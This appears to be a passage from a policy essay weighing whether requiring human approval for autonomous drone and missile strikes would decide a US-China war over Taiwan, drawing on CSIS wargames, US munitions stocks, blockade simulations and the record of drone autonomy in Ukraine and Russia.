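The next table shows the state of U.S. munitions in August 2026. The stocks and production rates come from *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The recovery dates are Park's projections in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis.

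| Missile | Main use | Left in August 2026 | Recent yearly production | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Shooting down aircraft and missiles | Fewer than 830 | 600 | After May 2029 |
| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles | Fewer than 280 of 452 | 96 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Long-range strikes on land targets | About 2,000 of 3,000 | Under 200 | Late 2030 |

American ships' own interceptors would take around two years to replace, and JASSMs between several months and a year.

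Weapon stocks are secret, and estimates of them differ widely. The CFR figures imply that about 40 percent of THAAD interceptors were gone by August. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) had already put the loss at 60 to 70 percent in May, and Seapower (2026) cites a CNN report of roughly 80 percent. The time needed to make more is less in doubt. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between the budget for an order and its last delivery, nearly three times the 18 months that Krepinevich's study uses to define a protracted war.

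Factories may speed up during a war, and manufacturers have already agreed to expand, but a country would probably still fight the first year mostly with the advanced missiles it had at the start. Changing how drones work in 90 days is faster than building up missile stocks. If a peacetime choice decided the first weeks, it would more likely be how many missiles to buy than whether to keep human approval.

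CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that US forces fired few or no LRASMs or other long-range antiship missiles in the Iran war. Those missiles did most to stop the landings in the war games, and they were already scarce. The 1,100 JASSMs equal about 30 percent of the number of JASSM-ERs in the 2023 games.

Patriot and THAAD interceptors help protect air bases, where the United States lost most of its aircraft in the games even before interceptor stocks fell. An invasion now would probably destroy more American aircraft on the ground, leaving fewer bombers and fighters to fire antiship missiles, so the missiles would do less damage. Cheap bombs could not easily replace them, because in the games Chinese air defenses were too strong for aircraft to come close enough to drop bombs in the opening weeks. Over Iran, US forces switched to cheap bombs once they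 had destroyed its air defenses.

In CFR's *Out of Ammo* (2026), Doshi, Horowitz and their colleagues go further, arguing that the United States no longer has enough weapons to counter the PLA and that expanding production only once a conflict begins "will be too late." Since the most advanced weapons take years to build, they want the Pentagon to buy large numbers of cheap drones and sensors within two years. Park is less pessimistic and thinks recent American combat experience may deter China, which last fought a war in 1979, until US stocks recover.

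### The island and the war

The CSIS invasion games measured only whether Taiwan kept its autonomy. When China lost, Cancian and colleagues thought the main challenge for the United States would be finding an acceptable way to end the fighting, not defeating the Chinese troops left on the island. The rules did not require Beijing to accept defeat, or Washington to stop fighting if Taipei fell.

The fight for Taiwan could therefore end in weeks while the war between China and the United States went on for months or years. Analysts who expect a short war and those who expect a long one may each be right about one of these conflicts. A peacetime choice about AI could then decide the fight for the island without deciding the wider war.

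Suppose Country A is the United States, and its rule on operator approval lets through enough extra Chinese transports for the PLA to capture a working port on day 21 and go on to take the island. Country A's autonomous drones arrive on day 90. In a 300-day war, it can still use them on equal terms with its enemy to defend Japan and the Philippines or to sink Chinese shipping. But to retake Taiwan it would have to make its own landing, which the games suggest is extremely hard. The rule would have led to Taiwan's loss of autonomy without deciding the wider war.

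In the CSIS games, the United States could not get any significant force onto Taiwan during the first month. When one American team tried to fly in an Army brigade, Chinese forces destroyed two of its three battalions in the air. Taiwan's troops would therefore have to fight with the weapons and software already on the island, so Taipei has much more reason than Washington to work out before a war which decisions its machines may make.

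Evidence about the wider war is older and thinner. *War with China*, a 2016 RAND study by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, compared short and long wars at low and high intensity, as they might have gone in 2015 and in 2025. It estimated losses and costs for each case instead of playing games, so there are no runs to compare. The RAND team thought that a clear American victory had once seemed probable, but that better Chinese weapons made inconclusive fighting with heavy losses on both sides increasingly likely. They still judged that China could not win a severe war in 2025, though a reviewer for the Lowy Institute considered this contestable. An inconclusive war would probably leave Country A time to adapt.

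Nuclear weapons might end the fighting over Taiwan and the wider war at the same time. In a later CSIS series, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reproduces, players could use nuclear weapons. The Chinese team's invasion faced defeat in twelve games, and the team recommended a nuclear strike in seven. Twice, the American team responded by withdrawing and accepting a Chinese enclave on Taiwan. Five games in all ended in a ceasefire with such an enclave.

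The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, held an exercise in which nuclear escalation began three weeks into a war set in 2030. It concluded that a nuclear exchange confined to the region could be indecisive. The American side's early reluctance to risk escalation ended in a conventional defeat. A single exercise built around nuclear escalation is weak evidence that such an exchange would happen, but this one suggests that even nuclear weapons might not end the war quickly.

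### A blockade would take longer

China could try to cut Taiwan off instead of invading it. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports on 26 games of a blockade that begins in 2028. In 21 of them, the organizers fixed how far each side would go, from China's coast guard boarding merchant ships without opening fire to the two sides bombing each other's bases. In the other five, the players chose for themselves.

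Each turn in the blockade games covered a week, and a game could run for 20 weeks, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the transcript of a public briefing. For each week, the organizers worked out which merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how much electricity the island could generate from the fuel they brought. The organizers named no winners and excluded nuclear weapons.

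How quickly a blockade would hurt Taiwan depends mainly on fuel. Natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil 20. Food was not a serious problem. When no ships got through, Taiwan's electricity output fell to a fifth of normal by week nine, which CSIS describes as enough only for emergency services. Country A's drones would arrive in week 13, after about a month of electricity at that level. The games do not show whether Taiwan's people would have given in by then.

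The outcome depended much more on whether the United States stepped in. On its own, Taiwan could beat a blockade by China's coast guard and maritime militia. When China used submarines and mines and the United States did not intervene, China destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan, even when the United States sent Taiwan munitions.

With American help, convoys usually kept the island supplied. In one example, Chinese forces attacked escorted convoys at sea, but neither side struck the other's territory. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35 percent of its peacetime level at one point but had recovered by the end of the 20-week campaign. The defenders lost more than 100 merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Country A would have had its new drones for the last seven weeks of that campaign, so its peacetime restraint would have led to heavier losses, but Taiwan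 would not have fallen.

Taiwan can lengthen the time to decision. CSIS compared how it would fare without imports after different preparations. In week eight, a Taiwan that had built up its stocks and made other preparations was still producing 80 percent of its normal electricity, while one that had moved away from coal and nuclear power and relied heavily on natural gas was producing 20 percent. Each extra week of fuel gives Taiwan and its partners another week to change their weapons and the rules for using them. A government that fears having to delegate decisions to AI before it is ready could gain time by stockpiling coal and oil.

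A blockade might turn into a faster war. In two of the five games in which players chose their own level of violence, the fighting grew into a general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. The defenders would at least have had some warning. Cancian suggests that the United States could wait a week or two before attacking Chinese forces, while it built a coalition, whereas in an invasion the same delay allowed China to land far more troops. He also found that blockading first was a poor way to prepare for an invasion, because it alerted other countries and China sometimes lost ships it would need for the landing. If an invasion came two months into a blockade, and Country A had begun work on its drones when the blockade started, the drones would arrive one month after the landing instead of three.

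## How much giving control to machines would change the first weeks

The CSIS games could not show whether Country A would do better if its drones attacked without an operator's approval. If the gain were small, Country A could keep requiring approval without giving up a decisive advantage, whether the war lasted three weeks or three years.

In the opening weeks, autonomy could help forces act faster, resist jamming and operate in larger numbers, but only part of that gain requires machines to choose their own targets.

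### More missiles than a crew can approve

Speed matters most in air defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), a Patriot unit typically has three operators in its control station and a radar that can track more than 100 potential targets. In semiautomatic mode, the computer classifies each object, checks whether it identifies itself as friendly and recommends what to shoot, and an operator decides whether to fire. Patriot still has an automatic mode that needs no operator decision, but the Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents.

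Letting a battery fire automatically helps when more missiles arrive than its crew has time to engage. In an invented example, the missiles attacking an air base are within the battery's reach for one minute, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, so the crew can fire 12 times. Each interceptor has a 75 percent chance of destroying its target. If 12 missiles arrive, three get through on average in either mode. If 40 arrive, an average of 31 get through when the crew approves each shot, but only ten when the battery fires automatically at all 40. Stopping the extra missiles could save many aircraft, since most of those lost in the CSIS games were on the ground.

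That advantage depends on having 40 interceptors ready to fire. With only 20, the automatic mode destroys 15 missiles and uses every interceptor. The crew destroys nine and has eight interceptors left, enough to stop about six missiles in a second wave, so both methods stop about 15 in total. The automatic mode stops them sooner, which helps if the base can use the time to get its aircraft into the air.

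Real batteries run out of interceptors. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages* (2026), retired colonel David Shank said that planners calculate the day each site will have none left. He also described a human decision-maker ordering each engagement. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that one US command shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months of conflict with Iran. That averages about three a day, although the attacks came in bursts.

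An attack on Taiwan could be much denser. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (Rosenbach, Lee and Russell, 2025) estimates that China has about 1,000 mobile short-range ballistic missiles across the strait, with a flight time of eight minutes. China might send drones ahead of them to use up Taiwan's interceptors, as Iran did against Israel in 2025, according to a 2026 Small Wars Journal article. The article also describes a new Chinese aircraft that can release up to 100 attack drones.

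An automatic defense that fired at everything would waste its interceptors on those drones. Human crews can hold their fire, and Shank says American crews let a missile land if it is heading for empty desert. Software could follow the same rule if it could tell the threats apart. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the US Army's missile defense command, wanted systems that could identify a threat and choose the right interceptor without human input, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). But he thought adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more.

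Missile defense is thus the strongest case for handing control to machines in the first hours of a war, but it gives little reason to do so in peacetime. The automatic mode already exists, so the Army could order crews to use it again when war looked imminent. The order would have to go out before the first salvo, since eight minutes might be too short for it to reach everyone.

### When jamming cuts the link

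Jamming affects weapons that need instructions during an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of Country A's drones get past the guns of a Chinese landing fleet. Under light jamming, 40 keep their radio link throughout, 40 lose it after an operator has picked a ship, and 20 lose it before that. Under heavy jamming, the numbers are 10, 30 and 60.

A drone with a working link hits 50 percent of the time. A drone that loses its link after the operator has picked a ship hits 40 percent of the time if it has onboard guidance, and never without it. A drone that has to find and choose a ship by itself hits 25 percent of the time. The table gives the expected number of hits.

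| Jamming | No onboard guidance | Guidance to a ship the operator picked | Software can also pick the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 36 | 41 |
| Heavy | 5 | 17 | 32 |

Under light jamming, guidance adds 16 hits and machine choice adds only five more. Country A could keep its approval rule and still get almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Under heavy jamming, it would lose nearly half its hits by keeping the rule.

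US policy also makes this distinction. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself for the last stretch. Ukraine's newer strike drones home in on targets semi-autonomously, which makes them much more resistant to jamming, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

The case for letting drones choose their own targets depends on where the jamming begins. If it begins a few kilometers from the target, an operator has usually seen the ship already, but if it covers most of the strait, the drone has to search alone. The Belfer Center researchers expect the PLA to disrupt all forms of communication, so they think Taiwan's defenders would eventually need fully autonomous weapons.

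### More drones than operators

The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Taiwan's cabinet wants to buy 208,200 one-way attack drones and 1,320 drone boats, though the parties were still debating the plan when it appeared. Launching all the attack drones over a month would mean 6,940 a day. If each flight took an operator an hour and each operator flew ten a day, Taiwan would need about 700 operators on duty, a number an army could train.

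The shortage of operators would appear when the fleet came within range and everyone needed to attack at once. If 1,000 drones had to strike within the same hour, Taiwan would need 1,000 operators. If software flew the drones and found the ships, an operator might spend only 30 seconds checking each picture before approving the strike. One person could then check 120 pictures an hour, so nine people could cover the whole attack.

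Large numbers of drones require automatic flying and searching much more than automatic approval of strikes. Automating flying and searching frees fewer operators if the drones arrive together, because approving 1,000 strikes within one minute would take 500 people, each approving two. At that rate, 120 strikes an hour per person, approval may become a reflex that adds little judgment.

### The plan to fill the strait with drones

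American commanders hope to prevent a quick Chinese victory by using large numbers of drones. Admiral Paparo told The Washington Post in 2024 that Beijing wanted a "short, sharp war" that would end before other countries could organize a response. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Taiwan With Attack Drones*, the Pentagon plans to deploy thousands of unmanned ships, aircraft and submarines before its crewed forces can arrive in strength. Paparo wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" and make the invaders "utterly miserable for a month."

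A month would help, but the United States might need longer to assemble all its forces. Air University's *Venomed Quills* (2024) cites a RAND estimate of up to 90 days. A month would also be too short for Country A's program. If the drones delayed the decision from day 21 to day 51, Country A's own new drones would still arrive 39 days after it, unless work on them had begun before the attack. The delay would be more useful for bringing in existing forces. Hanacek and Richards make this case for drones in *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, an essay for the maritime security forum CIMSEC, arguing that every day gained gives allies more time to respond.

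Taiwan may be better placed than the United States to carry out the plan. Unless US troops were already on the island, American drones would have to fly farther, so they would cost more and be fewer in number. CNAS's *Hellscape for Taiwan* (2026), by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, therefore adapts the plan for Taiwan's forces, in four layers. From 80 to 40 kilometers offshore, long-range drones in the air, on the surface and underwater would damage ships and use up their interceptors. From 40 to 5 kilometers, mines would slow the landing craft and steer them into the path of attack drones. Short-range drones would attack over the last 5 kilometers and on the beaches, where operators could see their targets.

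The layers differ in how much they need machine decisions. Jamming would probably cut off drones in the outermost layer from their operators, so Pettyjohn and Campbell would have them attack any ship their sensors find there. A person would choose the area and time but leave the choice of ship to the drone. By the US definition that is an autonomous weapon system, though a naval mine also attacks whichever ship sets it off. The mines in the middle layer need no new delegation. On the final run to the beach, an operator can pick a landing craft and let onboard guidance finish the attack. Since the plan puts the densest attacks close to shore, much of it could work under Country A's rule.

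Pettyjohn and Campbell also estimate that in the outer layer, a raid of 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon antiship missiles, without satellite navigation, might damage about ten ships. The drones alone would probably hit only two or three, assuming they are fairly unreliable and perform relatively poorly. If better software doubled the drones' hits, the raid would damage two or three more ships. The missiles, which Taiwan has in limited numbers, account for about seven of the original ten.

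### Doubts about drones and full autonomy

The Belfer Center study judged in February 2025 that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defense were at least five years away. Their software would need training data from a kind of war nobody has fought, and intelligence from Chinese exercises would not be enough. Battery power also limits them. In one hypothetical example, a 20-kilogram drone carries a 6-kilogram battery that stores 1,500 watt-hours. Flying and running its AI takes 3,000 watts, so it lasts half an hour and covers 25 kilometers at 50 kilometers an hour. From shore, it could reach the nearest part of the CNAS plan's middle zone but none of the outer zone.

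However, the study sets a high standard for its most autonomous weapons, which would have to interpret the intentions of people and objects around them and understand how a battle was changing. A drone that attacks any large ship inside a marked area could work with much less ability. AI software has also improved quickly since early 2025, although better software does not solve the battery problem. If Rosenbach, Lee and Russell are right about the date, neither side would have weapons that meet the study's standard in a war before 2030, and a peacetime rule against using them would do very little to weaken either side.

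The Belfer Center researchers also expect American leaders to limit autonomous weapons during a blockade, which they consider China's most likely move. Washington would be trying to make Beijing back down without starting a full war, and a machine might react too aggressively or too passively. The United States also could not easily use the weapons as a tripwire by announcing that they would attack any Chinese ship that crossed a line. Beijing might suspect that a person still had to approve the attack, and might test the threat a little at a time. The researchers do think leaders might use machines to collect intelligence or lay advanced mines.

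Better defenses made drones less effective in Ukraine from late summer 2024, according to the Belfer Center study, which expects Chinese guns, jammers and directed-energy weapons to have a similar effect. The study's answer is that this progress against semi-autonomous drones makes full autonomy more urgent. This is persuasive about jamming, because cutting the link does little harm to a drone that doesn't need one. But guns and high-power microwaves can destroy a drone whether a person or a machine chose its target. According to the China Maritime Studies Institute (2026) at the US Naval War College, Chinese experts want shipborne lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines.

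Others doubt that drones of any kind would help Taiwan much. Sam Roggeveen of Australia's Lowy Institute said in September 2026 that he did not think they would change the military balance (Focus Taiwan, *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China*, 2026). China can build them too, and it would still be close to the fighting and have more bases in the region. At the same event, Yau Hon-min of Taiwan's National Defense University said Taiwan should not expect to outproduce China, but should prepare to repair, replace and improve its drones during a war so that it could outlast its opponent. This approach would help Taiwan more in a long war than in a three-week one.

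Roggeveen's point about production is hard to dispute, but the two sides would use drones for different jobs. China has to carry an army and its supplies across open water, while Taiwan has to damage enough ships to stop it, so Taiwan could gain from drones even if China had more. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, think the defender does gain if Taiwan can buy drones cheaply, keep producing them, change its doctrine and overcome Chinese countermeasures.

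Wes Hutto doubts that Taiwan will meet such conditions. In the Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, he argues that its armed forces prefer conventional fighters and warships, and that its political parties disagree even about how serious the Chinese threat is. He says Taiwan has fewer than 50 medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. If he is right, Taiwan's main problem in the next few years would be a shortage of drones, which looser rules on human approval would not solve.

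The Belfer Center researchers conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to alter the military balance between the United States and China in the near term. They leave open the possibility that, in the far future, a state could gain a decisive advantage by using much better autonomous weapons aggressively from the first day. That would meet the first condition for restraint to be decisive, but their evidence suggests that the condition is not yet met.

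### Mistakes in the opening hours

Giving control to machines can also make the first weeks go worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, written by a specialist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes how the writer became less optimistic about using highly automated weapons safely, partly because supervising the machine, the job left to people, is hard to train for and hard to do.

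Small error rates add up when many aircraft are flying. Suppose 300 friendly flights a day pass within range of automatic batteries, and the software mistakes one in 100 for an enemy and shoots it down. Country A would lose three aircraft a day, or 63 in a 21-day war. That is nearly a quarter of the 270 aircraft the United States lost on average in the most likely CSIS scenario. At an error rate of one in 1,000, Country A would lose about six. A military needs many hundreds of test flights to learn which rate it has, and it can't fit those into the first week of a war. The same mistake also tends to recur, since every battery may be running the same version of the software.

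At sea there are fewer friendly ships to hit, and the Belfer Center researchers expect merchant ships to leave the area as tension rises. But fighting may start before they have left. China could also surround Taiwan with fishing boats from its maritime militia, which are hard to tell from civilian vessels. Drones with orders to attack every ship in a zone might sink a neutral freighter, or a Chinese coast guard ship whose captain had no orders to fight. If leaders in Washington and Beijing were still trying to stop the crisis, such a sinking could end their chance of doing so. A commander who waited to be certain of each target would avoid this mistake, but might let the first landing craft through.

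The preparations could bring the war forward. The Diplomat (2025) suggests that Beijing may see Taiwan's drone buildup as a threat it must counter before the new weapons are fully ready, though this is a guess about Chinese thinking. China's aircraft carrier *Shandong* came within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan during an exercise in April 2025, while both sides were racing to field swarms. If Beijing noticed Country A's 90-day program on day 30, then for the remaining 60 days, attacking at once might look better than waiting.

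## How fast armed forces have added autonomy during a war

The 90-day figure for Country A is invented. Armies have automated during earlier wars. In 1944, for example, radar-aimed guns defended Britain against German flying bombs. But the best evidence about AI comes from Ukraine and Russia, which have been adding autonomy to their weapons since 2022.

A state that wants its drones to attack without an operator's approval may have four jobs to do. Changing a setting or an order takes hours or days, updating software takes days or weeks, and making hardware in large numbers takes months. Training units and changing doctrine (how an army teaches its troops to fight) can take years. Some of these jobs can overlap, and some can be finished before a war.

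### From first step to wide use

Most of the Ukrainian dates below come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews and covers the war up to early 2025. Most of the Russian dates come from Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that both sides were working on machine vision, software that interprets a drone's camera picture, by mid-2023. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) is the source for the first sighting of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives the latest figure for interceptors, small drones that destroy other aircraft in flight.

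In the table, "last-stretch guidance" means onboard guidance to a target the operator has picked.

| Change | Early step | Wider use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software | Volunteers draw a digital map, 2016 | On the phones or tablets of almost all unit commanders, early 2025 | About 9 years |
| Automatic target recognition, Ukraine | Volunteers train software on road-camera footage, 2022 | Routine by July 2026 | About 4 years |
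| Last-stretch guidance, Ukraine | Work on machine vision under way, mid-2023 | Navigation assistance routine by July 2026 | About 3 years |
| Last-stretch guidance on Russia's Molniya drones | First reports of combat use, May 2024 | About 2,200 launches of one model in a month, September 2025 | 16 months |
| Russia's V2U | First sighting, September 2024 | Versions with no radio link, October–November 2025 | About 13 months |
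| Interceptor drones, Ukraine | Large-scale use, late 2024 | Nearly 30 percent of aerial kills, August 2026 | About 20 months |

All of these changes took more than 90 days, and some took longer than the table suggests. The V2U's designers must have started work well before anyone saw it in public. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023.

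But Ukraine and Russia had to find out what worked, while a state that starts now can copy or buy it. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, although encryption protects the software for longer. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, already mass-produces a guidance module that costs $50 to $100 and fits the most common small drones. Ninety days is probably too short for a state that has to invent its own autonomous drones, but it may be realistic for one that buys combat-tested guidance.

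### Changing a setting or an order

A drone pilot can hand over control in a moment if the software is already installed. With The Fourth Law's module, the pilot flips one switch, and the software tracks the target and flies the drone into it.

Ukraine lets software fly the last stretch of a drone's flight but does not let it choose the target. According to UNITED24 Media, the defense ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. A Ukrainian drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier, hitting "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. This is one man's account of one attack, and it doesn't show how often such drones would hit the wrong people. If it is accurate, Ukraine has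 kept its rule for about two years since it first had a crude way to attack without an operator.

Suppliers can change the settings of services that drone crews depend on. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service, took effect across all Ukrainian-held territory. Crews hunting Russian drones relied on the service, and Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* for that week reports that after three days every mission using it had failed. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, a brigade commander warns that without a replacement for Starlink, many strike crews could lose their effectiveness. A drone that needs no link avoids this risk, so dependence on a foreign supplier adds to the pressure to hand control to AI.

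### Updating software

The clearest example of a fast update is Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles over about 20,000 square kilometers. According to CSIS, when Russia uses a new type of drone, Zvook's team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the software, and then updates every station remotely.

The week starts only once the new drone is flying, and the method works only if there is a sound to learn. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, reported in November that some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors might miss Russian jet drones that make their final approach in silence. If so, a software update would not be enough, and Ukraine would need other kinds of sensors.

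Software also depends on data from the right kind of fighting. In 2022 the volunteers who later became the defense ministry's AI team trained software to spot Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles passed those cameras, and the team had to start again with drone footage, which showed targets from different angles and at different sizes. Country A would face the same problem if it trained its software in peacetime for a war that then took a different form. It would also have to keep retraining the software to cope with decoys and camouflage, which both sides in Ukraine use to fool target recognition.

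### Making the hardware in numbers

Adding autonomy to an existing drone can be quick. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module for this, but each new drone design needs several weeks to a month of manual adjustments. ZIR can make these adjustments once per design, and the factory then repeats them on every drone.

Adding autonomy to large numbers of drones took longer. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year.

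Russia scaled up its Molniya drone faster because it is simple. Volunteers first built Molniyas in garages from foam and plywood for about $300 each. Once the drone had worked in combat, the state paid to mass-produce it. Bondar reports that all the mass-produced versions now carry basic guidance for the last stretch of flight, which follows a contrasting, moving shape without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. In September 2025 Russia launched about five times as many Molniya-2s as Lancets, an older attack drone that costs around $50,000.

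Larger and more ambitious systems have developed slowly even in wartime. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented Grom, a combat aircraft meant to command a swarm of ten small drones. By 2024 the company was still showing a redesigned airframe, and a year later industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. The American company Skydio found in 2022 that Russian jamming defeated its older drone, which could not switch radio frequencies. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a better one.

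Money and factories eventually solve much of this. According to Kryzhanivska, Ukraine has set aside about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, or roughly 3,300 euros each. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts production of long-range drones at about 300 a day.

### Training units and changing doctrine

CSIS found that soldiers could master an autonomous mode in 30 minutes to a day, because the software does the hardest flying. This makes autonomy attractive to an army short of skilled pilots.

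Russia has taken years to build an organization that uses drones well. At the start of the invasion it had no structured drone training, and many commanders, shaped by earlier wars, resisted the shift to drones. Volunteers set up their own schools in 2022, with courses of two to three months. The defense ministry copied them in August 2024, when it created Rubicon, a center whose drone crews both fight and teach. Ukrainian units soon reported that Russian attacks were better coordinated. Russia established a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025, three years into the war, and the branch may open its own academy in 2027. Even so, some Russian contract soldiers get only three weeks of training in total before going to the front.

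Copying the general software that connects drones to commanders has also been slow. Ukraine's Delta grew from the 2016 map as soldiers asked for more features, and it now helps keep drones from colliding, identify friendly forces and stream live video. When Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper came out in July 2026, Russia had been fighting forces that used Delta for more than four years. The paper described Russia as urgently building an equivalent, Svod, after shelving a top-down system it had worked on for twenty years.

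### How far delegation has gone

By July 2026 drones were flying about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to the same CSIS paper. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, gave a figure of over 95 percent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The two figures are poor evidence of a rise over two months because they may not count the same strikes, and Fedorov was also calling for an "Army of Robots."

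A typical strike with one of these small drones takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Letting software approve the strike would free up only the commander.

Nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy, in which a person would give a machine a goal and it would plan its route, find a target and decide how to strike. Bondar and Mande think Russia's V2U has come closest. The drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and runs target-recognition software on an American-designed computer. By May 2025 it was flying 30 to 50 sorties a day, according to Telegram posts cited in Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us from June and July 2025,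 but no means of communication in those from October and November.

Bondar concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous. If so, it would meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is less demanding than end-to-end autonomy. The missing modem is good evidence that no operator was steering, but it is harder to establish what the software was choosing. Bondar cites a report from May 2025 that seven V2Us left their planned mission, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved in that attack.

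Russia has since gone further, striking Kyiv on December 2, 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Their computers cost about $100. Another analyst she cites, Ivan Luzghin, thinks Russia has been sending jet-powered drones over Kyiv in daylight partly to calibrate their guidance, using videos of the damage that residents post. If he is right, Russia is testing the software on a city full of civilians.

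Ukraine has delegated less, partly because the software still makes mistakes. In CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a Ukrainian specialist says trees can confuse the software and it sometimes takes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its choices. The Strategist reports that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting systems early in the war, and not all worked.

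Ukraine also gets much of the benefit of autonomy without letting software choose targets. The software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS estimates that this guidance raises the share of drones that strike on or near the target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so an attack needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The gain is smaller for the most skilled pilots, who already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time.

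This record is evidence against the claim that rivalry quickly forces militaries to hand over control. Ukraine has been fighting for survival, under heavy jamming and short of soldiers, and people still choose nearly all of its targets. This is only partly because of restraint. In early 2025 Ukrainian officials wanted to automate everything except the decision to attack, but CSIS also thought AI was not good enough for full autonomy. As the software improves, Ukraine will face more pressure to automate the decision to attack as well.

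### When the enemy adapts too

Faster adaptation doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage, because the other side adapts too. In 2026 Russia began using large numbers of jet-powered attack drones, which are faster and harder to intercept than propeller-driven ones. Ukraine's prime minister warned in November that Russia could launch 6,500 of them that month (Myronyshena 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 long-range drones of all types in that month's night attacks, of which about 2,800, or 44 percent, were jet-powered.

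Ukraine shot down about 82 percent of the total. On December 6 its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said it was now downing 80 percent of the jet-powered ones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If both figures are right, Ukraine's defenses are now nearly as effective against the faster drones as against drones overall. They still missed more than 1,100 drones in November's night attacks, and Drapatyi called the remaining 20 percent of jet-powered drones "a bloody awful situation for us."

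A state can also respond to a new weapon without copying it. Jamming is one of the strongest military reasons for giving drones more autonomy, yet many Ukrainian units have dealt with it by controlling drones through a long fiber-optic cable, which gives the enemy no radio signal to jam. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), these drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and shortens the drone's range, but the operator keeps control until the end of the flight.

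Country A might therefore be able to survive Country B's autonomous drones with guns, nets, decoys or cables instead of autonomous drones of its own. Some of this equipment could reach its troops before day 90. Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone-training project, said in September that the technology at the front can change within several months. If she is right, and Country A was still in the war, Country B's head start would begin to fade at about the time Country A finished its program.

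### Whether Taiwan could do the same

Taiwan would have much less time and room to adapt than Ukraine had. Ukraine is about 17 times the size of Taiwan, and its allies can send parts overland. Still, attacks on factories do not necessarily stop an army from adapting. Ukraine expanded its drone production under Russian bombardment, and workshops that build drones from foam and plywood are hard to find and easy to move.

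Small drones are cheap, but they still depend on world trade. The V2U uses Chinese motors and batteries. Bondar found that more than half of the AI-related components in captured Russian drones came from companies based in the United States. Russia could still get those parts through other countries despite sanctions. Under a blockade, Taiwan would have to rely largely on what it had stored, and in CSIS's blockade games its factories would also be short of electricity within weeks.

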